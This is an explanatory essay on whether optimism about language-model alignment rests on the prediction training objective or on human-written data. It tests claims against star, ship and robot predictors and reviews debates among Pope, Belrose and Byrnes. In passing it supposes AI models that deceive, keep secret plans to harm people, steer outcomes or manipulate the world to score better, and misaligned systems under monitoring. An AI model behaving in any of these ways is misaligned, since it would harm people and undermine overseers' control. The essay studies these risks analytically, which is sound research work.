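# Which reasons for optimism about language-model alignment come from the prediction objective, and which from human-written data

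## Background: what a predictor is trained to do, and on what

AI alignment means making AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Much of the theory predates today's language models and concerns agents that learn by pursuing a reward. Such an agent might plan far ahead, acquire aims nobody gave it, and raise its reward in ways its designers never wanted. But developers first train language models only to predict text, and some researchers see that as a reason for optimism.

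The reasons for optimism about language-model alignment are of two kinds. Some rest on the training objective, arguing that a system that only predicts has no reason to plan, want anything or cheat. Others rest on the data, arguing that because people wrote the text, the model picks up human concepts, human characters and a way of reasoning that people can read. Every large language model has both features, so the two kinds of reason are easy to confuse. They can be separated by looking at the same sort of model trained on star brightness, ship positions or robot video, which has the prediction objective but no human-written text.

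### The prediction loss

Self-supervised prediction means training a model to predict one part of a record from another part, with no human labels and no reward. When the model guesses the next word of a sentence, for example, the correct answer is the word that actually comes next in the record. A predictor is a model trained only in this way.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in that vocabulary. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the item that actually came next:

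L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the item at position t, N is the number of items, and θ is the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). This is the cross-entropy loss. The loss on an item is zero if the model gave the right item a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model minimizes its average loss by assigning probabilities that match the true frequencies, so if "port" follows a certain phrase a quarter of the time, the best probability to give it is 0.25. During training the earlier items come from the record, but in use the model picks an item from its own probabilities, appends it and predicts the next one.

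Nothing in the formula refers to words. In *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) trained existing language-model designs on time series such as energy use and weather. They divided each reading by the average size of the earlier readings in the series, then sorted the results into bins of equal width between −15 and 15. Of the 4,096 entries in the vocabulary, 4,094 were bins, used in place of words, and two were special markers.

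Suppose a text reads "The ship left the port", and the model gave "port" a probability of 0.25 after the first four words. The loss for that word is −ln 0.25, about 1.39. Suppose also that a thermometer has shown 18, 20 and 22 degrees and next shows 21. Dividing 21 by the average of the earlier readings, 20, gives 1.05, which falls into a bin about 0.15 degrees wide. If the model gave that bin a probability of 0.25, the loss is again 1.39. If it gave the bin 0.01, the loss is 4.61, as it would be for the word. The loss does not take into account which bins are next to each other, and Ansari and colleagues point out that the model has to learn this from the data.

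Many sensor models predict a number directly instead of a bin. In *The Scaling Law in Stellar Light Curves*, Pan, Ting and colleagues (2024) adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model design, to predict a star's next brightness reading. They used the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones in proportion to their size, so that extreme readings do not dominate. They describe this as equivalent to maximum likelihood with a bell curve of fixed width. For a bell curve centred on the prediction μ with fixed width σ, minus log p equals (x − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant, so minimising the squared error maximises the likelihood. The equivalence therefore holds strictly only for the small errors that the Huber loss squares.

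The choice of training objective matters when the future can branch. *TrAISformer* (Nguyen and Fablet, 2021) gives the example of a point at sea where half the ships turn left and half turn right. A model trained on squared error does best by predicting the middle, where no ship goes, while a model trained to assign probabilities to bins of position can put half its probability on each side. In the paper's test, the binned model's predictions of a ship's position two hours ahead were off by 0.94 nautical miles on average, compared with 10.64 for the same design trained on squared error. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, which took the best of 16 sampled tracks for models that can sample. But a version that always output the most probable bin was still off by only 2.88.

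A model can also learn to predict hidden values other than the next one. The model in *Astromer 2* (2025), also for star brightness, learns by filling in missing values. The formula above doesn't exactly describe this kind of self-supervised prediction.

### What the later stages of training change

Few people ever use a pure predictor of text. Developers usually train it much further, as they did with the first example system, Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its base model, meaning the language model before that further training, comes out of pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer inputs. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places midtraining between large-scale pretraining and task-specific work. Midtraining can use a smaller and more carefully chosen body of data,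 but like the other two stages it still trains the model to predict text.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent, usually in several steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning changes the data and keeps the loss: *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as the same next-token prediction, now on pairs of prompts and responses.
- Preference tuning changes the target, because the model now learns from pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, to favour the chosen one.
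- Reinforcement learning changes where the training signal comes from: the model writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-rated ones more likely.

The scorer can be a second model trained on human judgements, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains, or a fixed rule, such as one that checks the answer to a mathematics problem.

These steps can be separated. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several lines of post-training that start from one Olmo 3 base model with 7 billion parameters, including one that applies reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning. Any argument from the prediction objective has to account for these steps, because a deployed assistant has been through most of them and keeps a property of the predictor only if the later training leaves it in place.

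### A training corpus as the output of a camera

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) defines a "camera" as any operation that maps the world to a distribution of data. A literal camera does this with light. For a language model, the camera is the process by which events lead people to write things, some of that writing reaches the internet, and a developer's software collects it, filters it and cuts it into tokens. Under this definition, training on text is the same kind of task as training on frames from a security camera.

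A training run can be seen as combining two separate ingredients, a loss and a source of data. A developer can change the data without changing the loss. For example, if telescope readings are sorted into bins, the same formula and even the same network can be used to predict them instead of prose. This gives a test for any reason for optimism. A reason that rests only on the objective should hold equally well after the change, so one that fails depends on something in the text.

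Two cautions apply when swapping one kind of training data for another. First, the camera, meaning the process that turns the world into data, includes every choice about what to keep, so "ship data", like "text", can refer to many different datasets. Nguyen and Fablet removed moored ships and everything within a nautical mile of the coast, so their model was trained on open-water traffic and no harbour traffic. Second, the swap can change more than the subject matter. Sensor readings arrive in order of time, whereas the next word of a document need not describe a later event. Hubinger and colleagues treat the date of a text as another hidden fact that the model has to estimate.

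A predictor also learns about its camera, and it learns about the world only what the camera shows. Hubinger and colleagues use an example from earlier work on the same problem, in which a camera films a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the correct prediction of the next frame can be the same as if the diamond had never moved.

The training loss and the way the data was collected do not establish what happens inside the trained model. Hubinger and colleagues list several accounts of what a language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator of various humans, and a deceptive agent. They think current systems can plausibly be understood as predictive models of the world. But they grant that someone who knows only that a model was trained to predict cannot safely use it for anything, because it could behave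 in any way on unfamiliar inputs.

### Four example systems

Olmo 3's training data is full of agents, since people wrote the documents and appear in them. Because the data is text, actions appear mainly as descriptions. For example, a novel may describe a character opening a door, but it includes no recording of the movement.

*FALCO* (Zuo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used the Huber loss to train a GPT-2-style model on light curves, which are records of a star's brightness over time. The readings come from NASA's Kepler telescope, which measured each star about every 29 minutes between 2009 and 2013. The training set held 132,369 light curves with about 6.1 billion readings, and the model saw at most 200 readings at once, or about four days. Small networks that took the trained model's internal features as input could sort stars into eight types with 95% accuracy. The data contains no agents,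 words or actions. People influenced it only by choosing the patch of sky, building the telescope and writing the software that removes instrument noise.

Nguyen and Fablet's model predicts ship movements from Automatic Identification System messages, which ships broadcast by radio to report their positions. International rules require the system on vessels above a certain size, according to *AIS-Based Vessel Trajectory Prediction Using Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2026). The raw data was about 712 million messages sent by cargo ships and tankers in the first three months of 2019 and published by the Danish Maritime Authority. The model takes latitude, longitude, speed and course from each message, sorts each into bins, and is trained with the cross-entropy loss to predict the bins ten minutes later. The input contains no words. Crews steer the ships, but the data shows only the results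 of their decisions, such as a change of course, and not the orders to the helm or the reasons for them.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model, meaning a predictor of how an environment will change, often given a candidate action as input. In the first of two training stages, the system was given more than a million hours of internet video with patches hidden. One network turned the video into a representation, a compact set of numbers, and another predicted the representation of the hidden patches rather than their pixels. The loss was the absolute difference between prediction and target. Because a system that computes its own targets could score perfectly by making them all identical, the designers took the targets from a slowly updated copy of the first network.

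The second stage used under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The model received each frame together with an action, defined as the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening, and predicted the representation of the next frame. A second term in the loss trained the model to predict when given one of its own predictions as input. Assran and colleagues call this stage post-training, but it is still prediction, because the clips had no reward and no label for success or failure. To move a robot, they added a planner, a separate procedure that tries out candidate actions in the model and picks those whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

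This data is full of agents, from the people in tutorial videos to the unseen operator of the arm. Neither training stage used language data, so words occur only where a camera happened to film them. Of the four systems, this is the only one that takes recorded actions as a separate input.

### The claims to test

The case for optimism about language models consists of seven claims, and different writers hold different combinations of them. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, include the first claim in their definition of a predictive model.

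| Claim | What it says | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No looking ahead | The model is myopic: it chooses each output for its own accuracy, and not for its effect on later inputs or later scores. | A worse prediction now that makes later items easier to predict |
| No goals of its own | The model outputs probabilities and has no preference about how the world turns out. | A steady push towards one outcome, whatever the input |
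| No reward to hack | Prediction training offers no score that a model could raise in a way its designers did not intend. | A falling loss without better predictions |
| Human concepts | The model sorts the world into roughly the categories that people use. | Accurate predictions from categories that no person would recognise |
| Personas and norms | Text supplies personas, the characters a model learns to simulate, along with standards of good conduct. | An assistant with no decent character to draw on |
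| Readable reasoning | The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, is in human language, and people can check it. | Decisive steps that appear nowhere in the written reasoning |
| Imitation of human behaviour | A model trained on records of people does roughly what a person would do in the same place. | Conduct outside the human range |

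## How to sort a claim by what it rests on

Writers usually state each of the seven claims in a single sentence, which can combine different kinds of premises. For example, "language models are safe because they only imitate people" combines a premise about how developers train the model ("only imitate") with one about who wrote the data ("people"). The first premise still holds for a model of ship movements, but the second holds only partly. The procedure below separates such premises and tests them one at a time.

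### The procedure

1. Restate the claim as an argument with numbered premises, including any that the writer left unstated.
2. Keep the prediction objective and change the data. If a developer trained the same network on star brightness, would the premise still be true?
3. Keep the data and change the objective. If a developer used the same human text for something other than prediction, would the premise still be true?
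4. Label the premise. An objective premise holds after the change of data but fails after the change of objective. A content premise fails after the change of data but holds after the change of objective. A joint premise fails after either change, because it needs both prediction and human data. A premise that holds after both changes rests on something else, such as the developer's access to the network.
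5. Note any assumption about use, such as whether the model goes on learning after release, or whether a planner acts on its predictions.

Step 2 works best with more than one kind of replacement data. Star brightness data involves neither people nor words, while ship tracks contain no words but still reflect people's decisions. A premise that fails for stars but holds for ships therefore depends on human behaviour, not on language.

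Step 3 is harder to carry out cleanly. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, so changing the objective also changes the data. A cleaner comparison keeps the human documents but trains the network on a different objective, such as estimating the ratings readers gave them. If the network still learns the same thing, the prediction objective was not essential.

A premise's label shows what would have to stay the same for the premise to remain true, not whether it is true now. If an argument needs all its premises, it fails for a model trained on sensor data when any one content premise fails there, even if the others hold.

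### Two claims sorted

The table applies steps 2 and 3 to two sample claims, with "Reward" standing for reinforcement learning.

| Training | "Training never rewards the model for getting a result" | "The model has learned what people approve of" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, human text | Holds | Holds, at least roughly |
| Prediction, star brightness | Holds | Fails |
| Reward, human text | Fails | Depends on the reward |
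| Reward, sensor data | Fails | Fails, unless people supply the reward |

The first claim holds for a base model because the next word is already in the record and no output can change it. It also holds for a model that predicts star brightness, which no output can change either. The claim fails when a developer rewards correct answers to mathematics problems, even if people wrote every problem, and when a controller that reads ship positions earns a reward for reaching port. The claim depends on the objective rather than the data, so it is an objective premise. It describes only the training, so an optimist who concludes that the model has no goals also needs the premise that networks acquire goals only when training rewards results.

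The second claim holds for a text predictor because predicting reviews, apologies and advice columns requires some knowledge of what people approve of. It fails for a predictor of star brightness, whose data contain no human judgements. A network trained on human text with a reward would learn what readers like if it earned the reward by estimating their ratings, but need not if it earned the reward by spotting spelling mistakes. The ship controller learns only what gets it to port, unless people watch and rate its manoeuvres and so put their judgements into the reward. The claim needs human judgements from somewhere but does not need prediction, so it is a content premise.

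The premise that a model continues a document roughly as its human author would would rest on both the prediction objective and human-written data. A model that predicts a star's brightness continues a curve, but the curve has no human author. A network that estimates ratings doesn't continue anything, even if it is trained on human-written text.

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, have made similar distinctions in passing. One wrote that the hope for language models combines the premise that the model itself is not an agent with the premise that the character it simulates imitates a human. The first is usually an objective premise and the second is a joint one. According to the commenter, the underlying model might become an agent, which reinforcement learning could cause, or the simulation might be imperfect, which reinforcement learning could help with.

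Asked why predicting reality would give a system human-friendly preferences, another commenter replied that language models learn to predict human-generated text, not reality. The commenter said this is how they come to use human categories and understand human values in detail. The commenter also saw a danger in this, because many people are not especially moral or wise and few would be safe with enormous power. On this view, human-written data brings in human faults along with human values.

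### Pope's objections to Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued on the Bankless podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, answered him point by point and put his own estimate of doom at around 5%. One of his main arguments is that AI minds will be closer to human minds than Yudkowsky expects. It has roughly these steps:

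1. Few learning processes can build powerful minds, and those of current AI and the human brain are alike: mostly self-supervised prediction, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning.
2. Once the learning process is fixed, the data does most to determine what kind of mind results, because learning processes are much simpler than data.
3. The data for powerful AI comes mostly from human text.
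4. Powerful AI will therefore resemble humans more than the shared learning process alone would suggest.

The likeness in step 1 depends on the objective. It would still hold for a network trained on star brightness with the same mixture, but not for one trained entirely by reward. Step 2 is about neural networks in general and should hold for both. Step 3 is about the data, so it fails for the star-brightness network. For that network, step 2 also counts against the conclusion, because if data matters more than the learning process, a model that has learned only from stars should be very unlike a person. Pope himself writes that most of the difference between an image model and a language model is the data.

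His evidence for step 2 includes an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters out of nearly 30 million. Because the experiment used images, it is evidence about neural networks in general, not just language models. But a commenter pointed out that the researchers had also worked to find the right 40 directions in which to adjust the network, so the figure understates how much they had to specify.

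Pope also argues that developers' success in teaching a behaviour roughly follows the amount of data that demonstrates it. He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had said that it would be hard to get an AI to duplicate a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world as a side effect. There are no examples of anyone duplicating a strawberry this way, but there are many of people acting on human values and of chatbots being helpful and honest.

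The general rule about examples holds for any training data, but text supplies examples that other data lacks. A corpus of ship tracks, for instance, shows how crews steer but contains no examples of telling the truth or following written instructions. Pope's premise also gives the least support for work that nobody has done yet, which is a problem if people want AI for such work. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's task was meant to require new science, so the lack of human examples was part of the difficulty.

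Pope also draws two contrasts between AI training and evolution. The first, a content premise, is that evolution could not make early humans care about genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas an AI will presumably have a concept of human values while developers are training it. The second is that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, acts directly on what the network has learned, while evolution shaped only the human learning process. This second contrast holds for any data and any objective, as long as developers train with gradient descent.

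The passage that most resembles an objective premise concerns goals. Yudkowsky guessed that a system trained very hard to predict humans might come to like tiny things that count as human but are easier to predict. Pope answered that predicting text is what GPT models do, not what they want. His reason is that optimising a network for any objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective, and elsewhere he applies the same reasoning to rewards. By the procedure, this premise holds after both changes, so it gives no reason to trust a predictor more than a system trained by reward. It also rules out only the goal of scoring well in training and leaves open whether the network has others.

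Pope offers two pieces of evidence, which belong under different labels. The first is that the brain learns to predict what the eyes will see, yet people do not sit in dark rooms to make the task easier. This example involves sensory data, so it is relevant to sensor models. Pope later added that he had overclaimed, because the brain may reward something like predictability and people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings. The second is that when a prompt tells language models they can influence their future training data, they choose texts according to the prompt rather than simply picking the easiest ones to predict. They apparently play whatever role the prompt describes. A model needs human text to play such a role, and a model that predicts star brightness could not process the prompt.

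### Belrose and Pope's "AI is easy to control"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay "AI is easy to control" (2023) puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes several of its premises and disputes them. Restated, four of them are:

1. AIs are "white boxes": developers can inspect and adjust every parameter, and they control everything the system takes in.
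2. Gradient descent would remove a secret plan to harm people, because the circuitry behind the plan could be put to use in improving performance.
3. Developers can run an experiment as often as they like, resetting the AI's memory each time.
4. Developers play the part for an AI that inborn drives play for a person, or in the essay's words, "we are the innate reward system".

None of these involves prediction or human text. The developers of a star-brightness model can read every parameter, choose every input and restart from a saved copy. The developers of a system trained by reward can do the same, as long as they test a copy that has stopped learning. Premises 1 and 3 hold after both changes, so they rest on access to the network.

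Byrnes nevertheless argues that nearly the whole essay would have to be discarded if future AI is trained very differently from current language models. He expects "brain-like" AI that learns from rewards and keeps changing its parameters as it works. Against premise 1, he points out that a person lying in bed can work out something new about string theory without any outside input, so controlling an AI's inputs may give little control over what it concludes. Against premise 3, he argues that an AI that learns continuously becomes a different system after reading the morning newspaper, so the results of earlier experiments may no longer hold.

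Byrnes objects to premise 2 because people can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains do not necessarily overwrite it. He suspects the difference lies in how a system that learns from rewards updates its desires. Such systems often use temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate of future reward towards a slightly later estimate. Byrnes considers this a much cruder tool than gradient descent. If he is right, premise 2 fails when the objective changes, so it counts as a premise that rests on the objective.

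Belrose replied that the arguments do not depend on AI being anything like a language model. She said they need only "white-box" optimisation, in which developers adjust the network's parameters directly. Premise 4 means only this too. Developers could let an AI keep learning during their experiments and see what happens. Another commenter added that studying a person closely for a year would not become worthless once that person read a newspaper. Byrnes answered that the fair comparison was with years of learning on the job.

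Sorting the premises narrows this disagreement to what happens when the objective changes and when the model keeps learning in use, which steps 3 and 5 address. Neither side's case depends on replacing text with telescope readings. Belrose has a good answer for changes that developers can reproduce in testing, but it does not cover changes that build up over years in situations no test included.

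The premises about access also do not establish the essay's conclusion that people can easily instil their values in an AI, because people can be able to adjust a network without knowing which adjustments would improve it. With language models, people rate the responses, and Byrnes notes that the resulting reward captures the preferences of human adults, not their inborn drives. People can rate an answer as honest or kind, but they can rate a predicted brightness only for accuracy. The argument therefore needs an unstated premise about content, that the model's outputs are of a kind people can judge by their values.

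*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* accepts that an AI will find it easy to predict what people want. It objects that what the AI cares about may match what people want only under narrow training conditions, and that the two may diverge as circumstances change and the AI becomes more capable. Human text can supply knowledge of what people want, but the claim that an AI will also care about it rests on another, unstated premise.

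The essay's case also rests on an assumption about how capable the AI will be. One commenter agreed that developers have better access to networks than to brains and better control over inputs and rewards. But the commenter could not tell whether the essay was about language models not much smarter than the smartest people, where the commenter was also very optimistic, or about systems far beyond them. The essay proposes getting from the first to the second by having each generation of controllable AI help control the next. That plan needs AI that can understand the problem and explain its findings, so it relies on content that a star-brightness model lacks. It also needs control to carry over between generations. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that monitoring might keep a misaligned generation harmless for a while without making it a trustworthy helper, particularly on tasks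 too hard for people to check.

### Common sorting errors

One error is to treat "self-supervised" as a safety property. The term describes how a system was trained, not what it will do or how people will use it. If the brain learns mostly by self-supervised prediction, as Pope argues, then a system can learn mostly that way and still have goals. Those goals may come from the small remainder of reward learning, but then a model's safety depends on the absence of that remainder. It also depends on how people use the model. V-JEPA 2 learned only by prediction, yet its designers put it inside a planner.

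People also credit self-supervision with benefits that come from training on a fixed dataset. A reply under Pope's post argues that the visual cortex and a base model both have little influence over their future training data, whereas a system that learns as it acts can fall into self-reinforcing loops. But a fixed dataset and a prediction objective are separate features, so an argument that relies on both should list them separately. A developer can apply reinforcement learning to a fixed log of past actions, or keep training a predictor on web pages that contain its own outputs.

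Another error is to treat good behaviour by a text model as evidence about prediction in general. Pope reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave sensible answers about avoiding inputs that would make them misbehave, and he takes this as a sign that they already have a weak preference against being manipulated. Those systems were trained to predict, on human text, and then trained further as assistants, so we cannot tell from their answers which of the three was responsible. To credit the objective, a researcher would need to find a comparable property in a predictor trained without text. Likewise, if a text model lies, it may have learned this from liars in its data, in which case the lie is no evidence against predictors of star brightness.

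The opposite mistake is to overlook text inside a model that people describe as a sensor model. A commenter under Pope's post asked whether the methods that keep a chatbot from offending users would also keep a "biologist-bot", trained with added protein data, from accidentally killing patients. The reply said this depends on how the system connects language with biology. If it alternates between planning in words and writing out biological sequences, and the words correctly describe the sequences, then training on language should also constrain the biology. If the words and sequences are not properly connected, the training constrains only the words, but the system also loses the benefit of planning in language. If the system handles biological data without using language, training on language might have little effect on it.

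Good behaviour by the first kind of system would therefore say little about prediction from biological data alone, because human text had a part in producing it. To find such text, a reader should check whether the developers:

- started from the parameters of a trained language model;
- paired the measurements with captions or written labels;
- attached a language model to interpret instructions or choose actions;
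- used a model trained on text to select or score the data.

A network can use a language model's design without being trained on any text. Pope notes that the transformer, the design behind current language models, works with almost no modification on images, audio and games. A GPT-2-style network trained only on star brightness therefore involves no human writing if it starts from random parameters, rather than from the parameters GPT-2 learned from text.

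## Checking the claim that a predictor does not steer its own future inputs

The first of the seven claims is that a predictor is myopic, so it does not use its outputs to steer what comes later. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives an extreme example of what myopia would rule out, a predictor that turns the world into a supercomputer to predict better. A purely predictive model would do this only when predicting an agent that would do it.

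Steering can also be much more modest. A forecaster whose announcements influence events could give a slightly wrong forecast now to make later events easier to predict. Whether training encourages this depends on where the next input comes from and how the developer adds up the losses.

### Why fixed records give no credit for steering

During training on a fixed record, the next input is whatever the record contains, even if the model predicted something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If a ship turned left in 2019, the next input is its position after the turn, even if the model gave a left turn a probability of only 0.1. A distorted forecast therefore makes the current prediction less accurate without making later inputs easier to predict.

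For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6 and the next event is a coin toss. An honest forecast of the first event has an expected loss of −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and the coin toss adds 0.693. Now suppose that announcing 0.9 for the first event would make the outcome of the second certain. The expected loss on the first event rises to −0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 = 0.984, but the loss on the second falls to zero, so the total falls from 1.366 to 0.984.

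| Forecast and setting | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, either setting | 0.673 | 0.693 | 1.366 |
| 0.9, live stream that the forecast influences | 0.984 | 0 | 0.984 |
| 0.9, fixed record | 0.984 | 0.693 | 1.677 |

Training on the two-step total loss over the live stream favours a prediction of 0.9. On a fixed record it favours 0.6, because the second event stays a coin toss whatever the model predicts. Training on the live stream also favours 0.6 if each update uses only the loss from the current step, because that loss is 0.673 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.984 for 0.9.

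The claim that training gives a predictor no credit for steering its future inputs rests on the prediction objective, but it also depends on the developer continuing to use fixed records or scoring each step separately.

V-JEPA 2 is a partial exception among the example systems. Part of its training feeds its own predictions back to it as inputs, so an earlier prediction can affect a later loss. But the targets still come from recorded video, so no prediction can make the robot's actual movements easier to predict.

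Training that gives no credit for steering also doesn't guarantee that the model will never steer. A model that had somehow learned the goal of long-run accuracy could give honest forecasts on every fixed record and still exaggerate when its forecasts influenced events.

### Computing ahead within one document

A language model can prepare for later words in a training document without steering its future inputs, because the document doesn't change. While processing one word, the model can compute something useful for predicting a word ten positions later and store it in its internal activity. The model can use that activity when it processes later words, so the training signal from a later word also adjusts how the model processes earlier ones.

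Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two explanations of how a model's processing of one token can help it predict later ones. In "pre-caching", the model computes something of no use for the current prediction because it will help later. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps the current prediction happens to help later ones too. To separate the two, they trained models in which the loss on one token could not adjust the processing of earlier tokens. These models could still use their activity from earlier tokens, but training did not reward preparing it for later use.

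They first used an artificial task with random numbers, in which the model sometimes had to output the sum of ten sine values calculated from earlier numbers. A small network does best if it calculates each sine as its number arrives. When the task required the sum 30% of the time, the normal model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

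On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A model with the GPT-2 design had a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. But in a separate test on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size. The GPT-2 experiment used a model of 124 million parameters and passages of 64 tokens, so it is weak evidence about current models.

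In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) traced where such preparation comes from. They trained a small network on randomly generated games of Othello and examined how it represented squares that had no effect on the legal next moves. The loss on later moves helped produce these representations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 3.05 on their measure of influence. For squares that did affect the legal next moves, the interval included zero.

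Computing ahead doesn't depend on human text, because random games and random numbers have no human author. It should also appear in a sensor model whenever early calculation helps predict later readings.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Anthropic reported on how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, components that each respond to a recognisable concept. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

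The researchers then changed those features to test whether they affected the model's output. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to end the line with "habit" and to choose different words leading up to it. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the next line end with the injected word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

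Anthropic had already post-trained Claude 3.5 Haiku as an assistant, so this result cannot show what prediction training does alone. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. The researchers altered each model's activity at the end of the first line to favour another rhyme, and most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. They also removed the first line and the final rhyming word and asked the model to fill in that word. All the models restored the rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the words in between had been leading up to it.

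Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a stricter test and found less planning. They counted a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word caused it to produce both that word and a context suited to it. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, a family of open models, passed on a simple task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" made it choose "an" over "a". In rhyming couplets, the researchers could change the larger models' final rhyme. The wording before the rhyme changed too, but it did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

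The two papers disagree mainly about whether models write towards the rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line's wording pointed to its rhyme at all, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether changing the planned rhyme produced wording that better suited the new one. A line can pass Maar and colleagues' test, which is the easier one, because its subject already suggests the last word.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that information about the coming rhyme appears at the line break in larger open models. The evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen caution that a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

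Human poets plan their rhymes, so a good guess at the rhyme helps a model predict the words that lead up to it. When a model plans rhymes in its own poem, this may look like steering, because the words it writes become its later inputs. But training on a fixed document does not reward a model for predicting an earlier word, such as "like", less accurately to make a later rhyme, such as "rabbit", easier to predict.

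Evidence of steering would be a model that predicts the current word less accurately in order to make later words easier to predict. The poetry experiments do not test for this. In the closest measurement, Wu and colleagues trained a separate model that could read the normal model's past activity but did not have to prepare for later words itself. Its loss was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the normal model. Preparing for later words therefore reduced the normal model's accuracy very little, and even that reduction reflects limited capacity rather than an attempt to influence the text.

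Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan, because the training text supplies the next word, such as "an", even when the model failed to predict it. Reinforcement learning differs because the model continues from words it generated itself, and a reward for the whole response can reinforce an early word that made a good ending possible.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

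When people act on a forecast, their actions can change the data that developers later collect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and studies what happens when developers retrain on the changed data.

Suppose an app announces the chance q that a petrol station will run out of fuel today, and drivers rush to fill up when q is high, so the true chance is 0.2 + 0.7q. If the app announces 0.3, the station runs out on 41% of days. The developer retrains the app on data from those days, so it now announces 0.41, which raises the true chance to 0.487. Each round of retraining closes 30% of the remaining distance to 0.667, where the announced chance equals the true chance.

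Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same forecast. They work out when retraining reaches a stable point with nearly minimal loss.

In this example, every round of training fits the model to a fixed record and does not reward it for causing a shortage. Yet the station ends up running out two days in three, compared with one day in five if the app announced zero. The forecasts cause the extra shortages, but training did not select those shortages for making prediction easier. A myopic model can therefore still produce a harmful self-fulfilling forecast.

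The definitions in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) show that a stable forecast need not be the one with the lowest loss. A stable forecast is the best fit to the data that it already produces, whereas finding the optimal one also requires counting how a different forecast would change the data. In the fuel example, the stable forecast of 0.667 has an average loss of 0.637 nats. Announcing 0.96 would raise the true chance of a shortage to about 0.87 and reduce the average loss to 0.448 nats, even though it would overstate that chance and cause more shortages.

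*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods that look for stable points settle on the forecast with the highest loss. Something similar happens if the true chance of a shortage is 0.15 + 0.7q, where q is the announced forecast. Retraining settles at 0.5, where the outcome is as hard to predict as a coin toss and the expected log loss is 0.693. Announcing 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.589. In this example, ordinary retraining misses a forecast that would lower the loss by steering the outcome.

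Retraining does not always settle smoothly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes repeated retraining as the basic route to stability, but notes that it has limits and that some versions slow it down to prevent large jumps. Such methods make the forecasts settle, but they may settle on an outcome that nobody wants.

### What an accuracy score rewards

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true chances. This guarantee normally relies on the assumption that the forecaster does not influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption and quotes an explicit 1956 statement of it.

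Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when predictions can influence outcomes, proper scoring rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world. He also constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this problem in his model of yes-or-no forecasts.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) looked for rules that reward forecasts for staying accurate after people hear them. They found that the forecast with the best expected score generally does not match what the expert believes will happen once that forecast is public. In the fuel example, the best-scoring forecast is 0.96, but the chance after publishing it is only 0.87.

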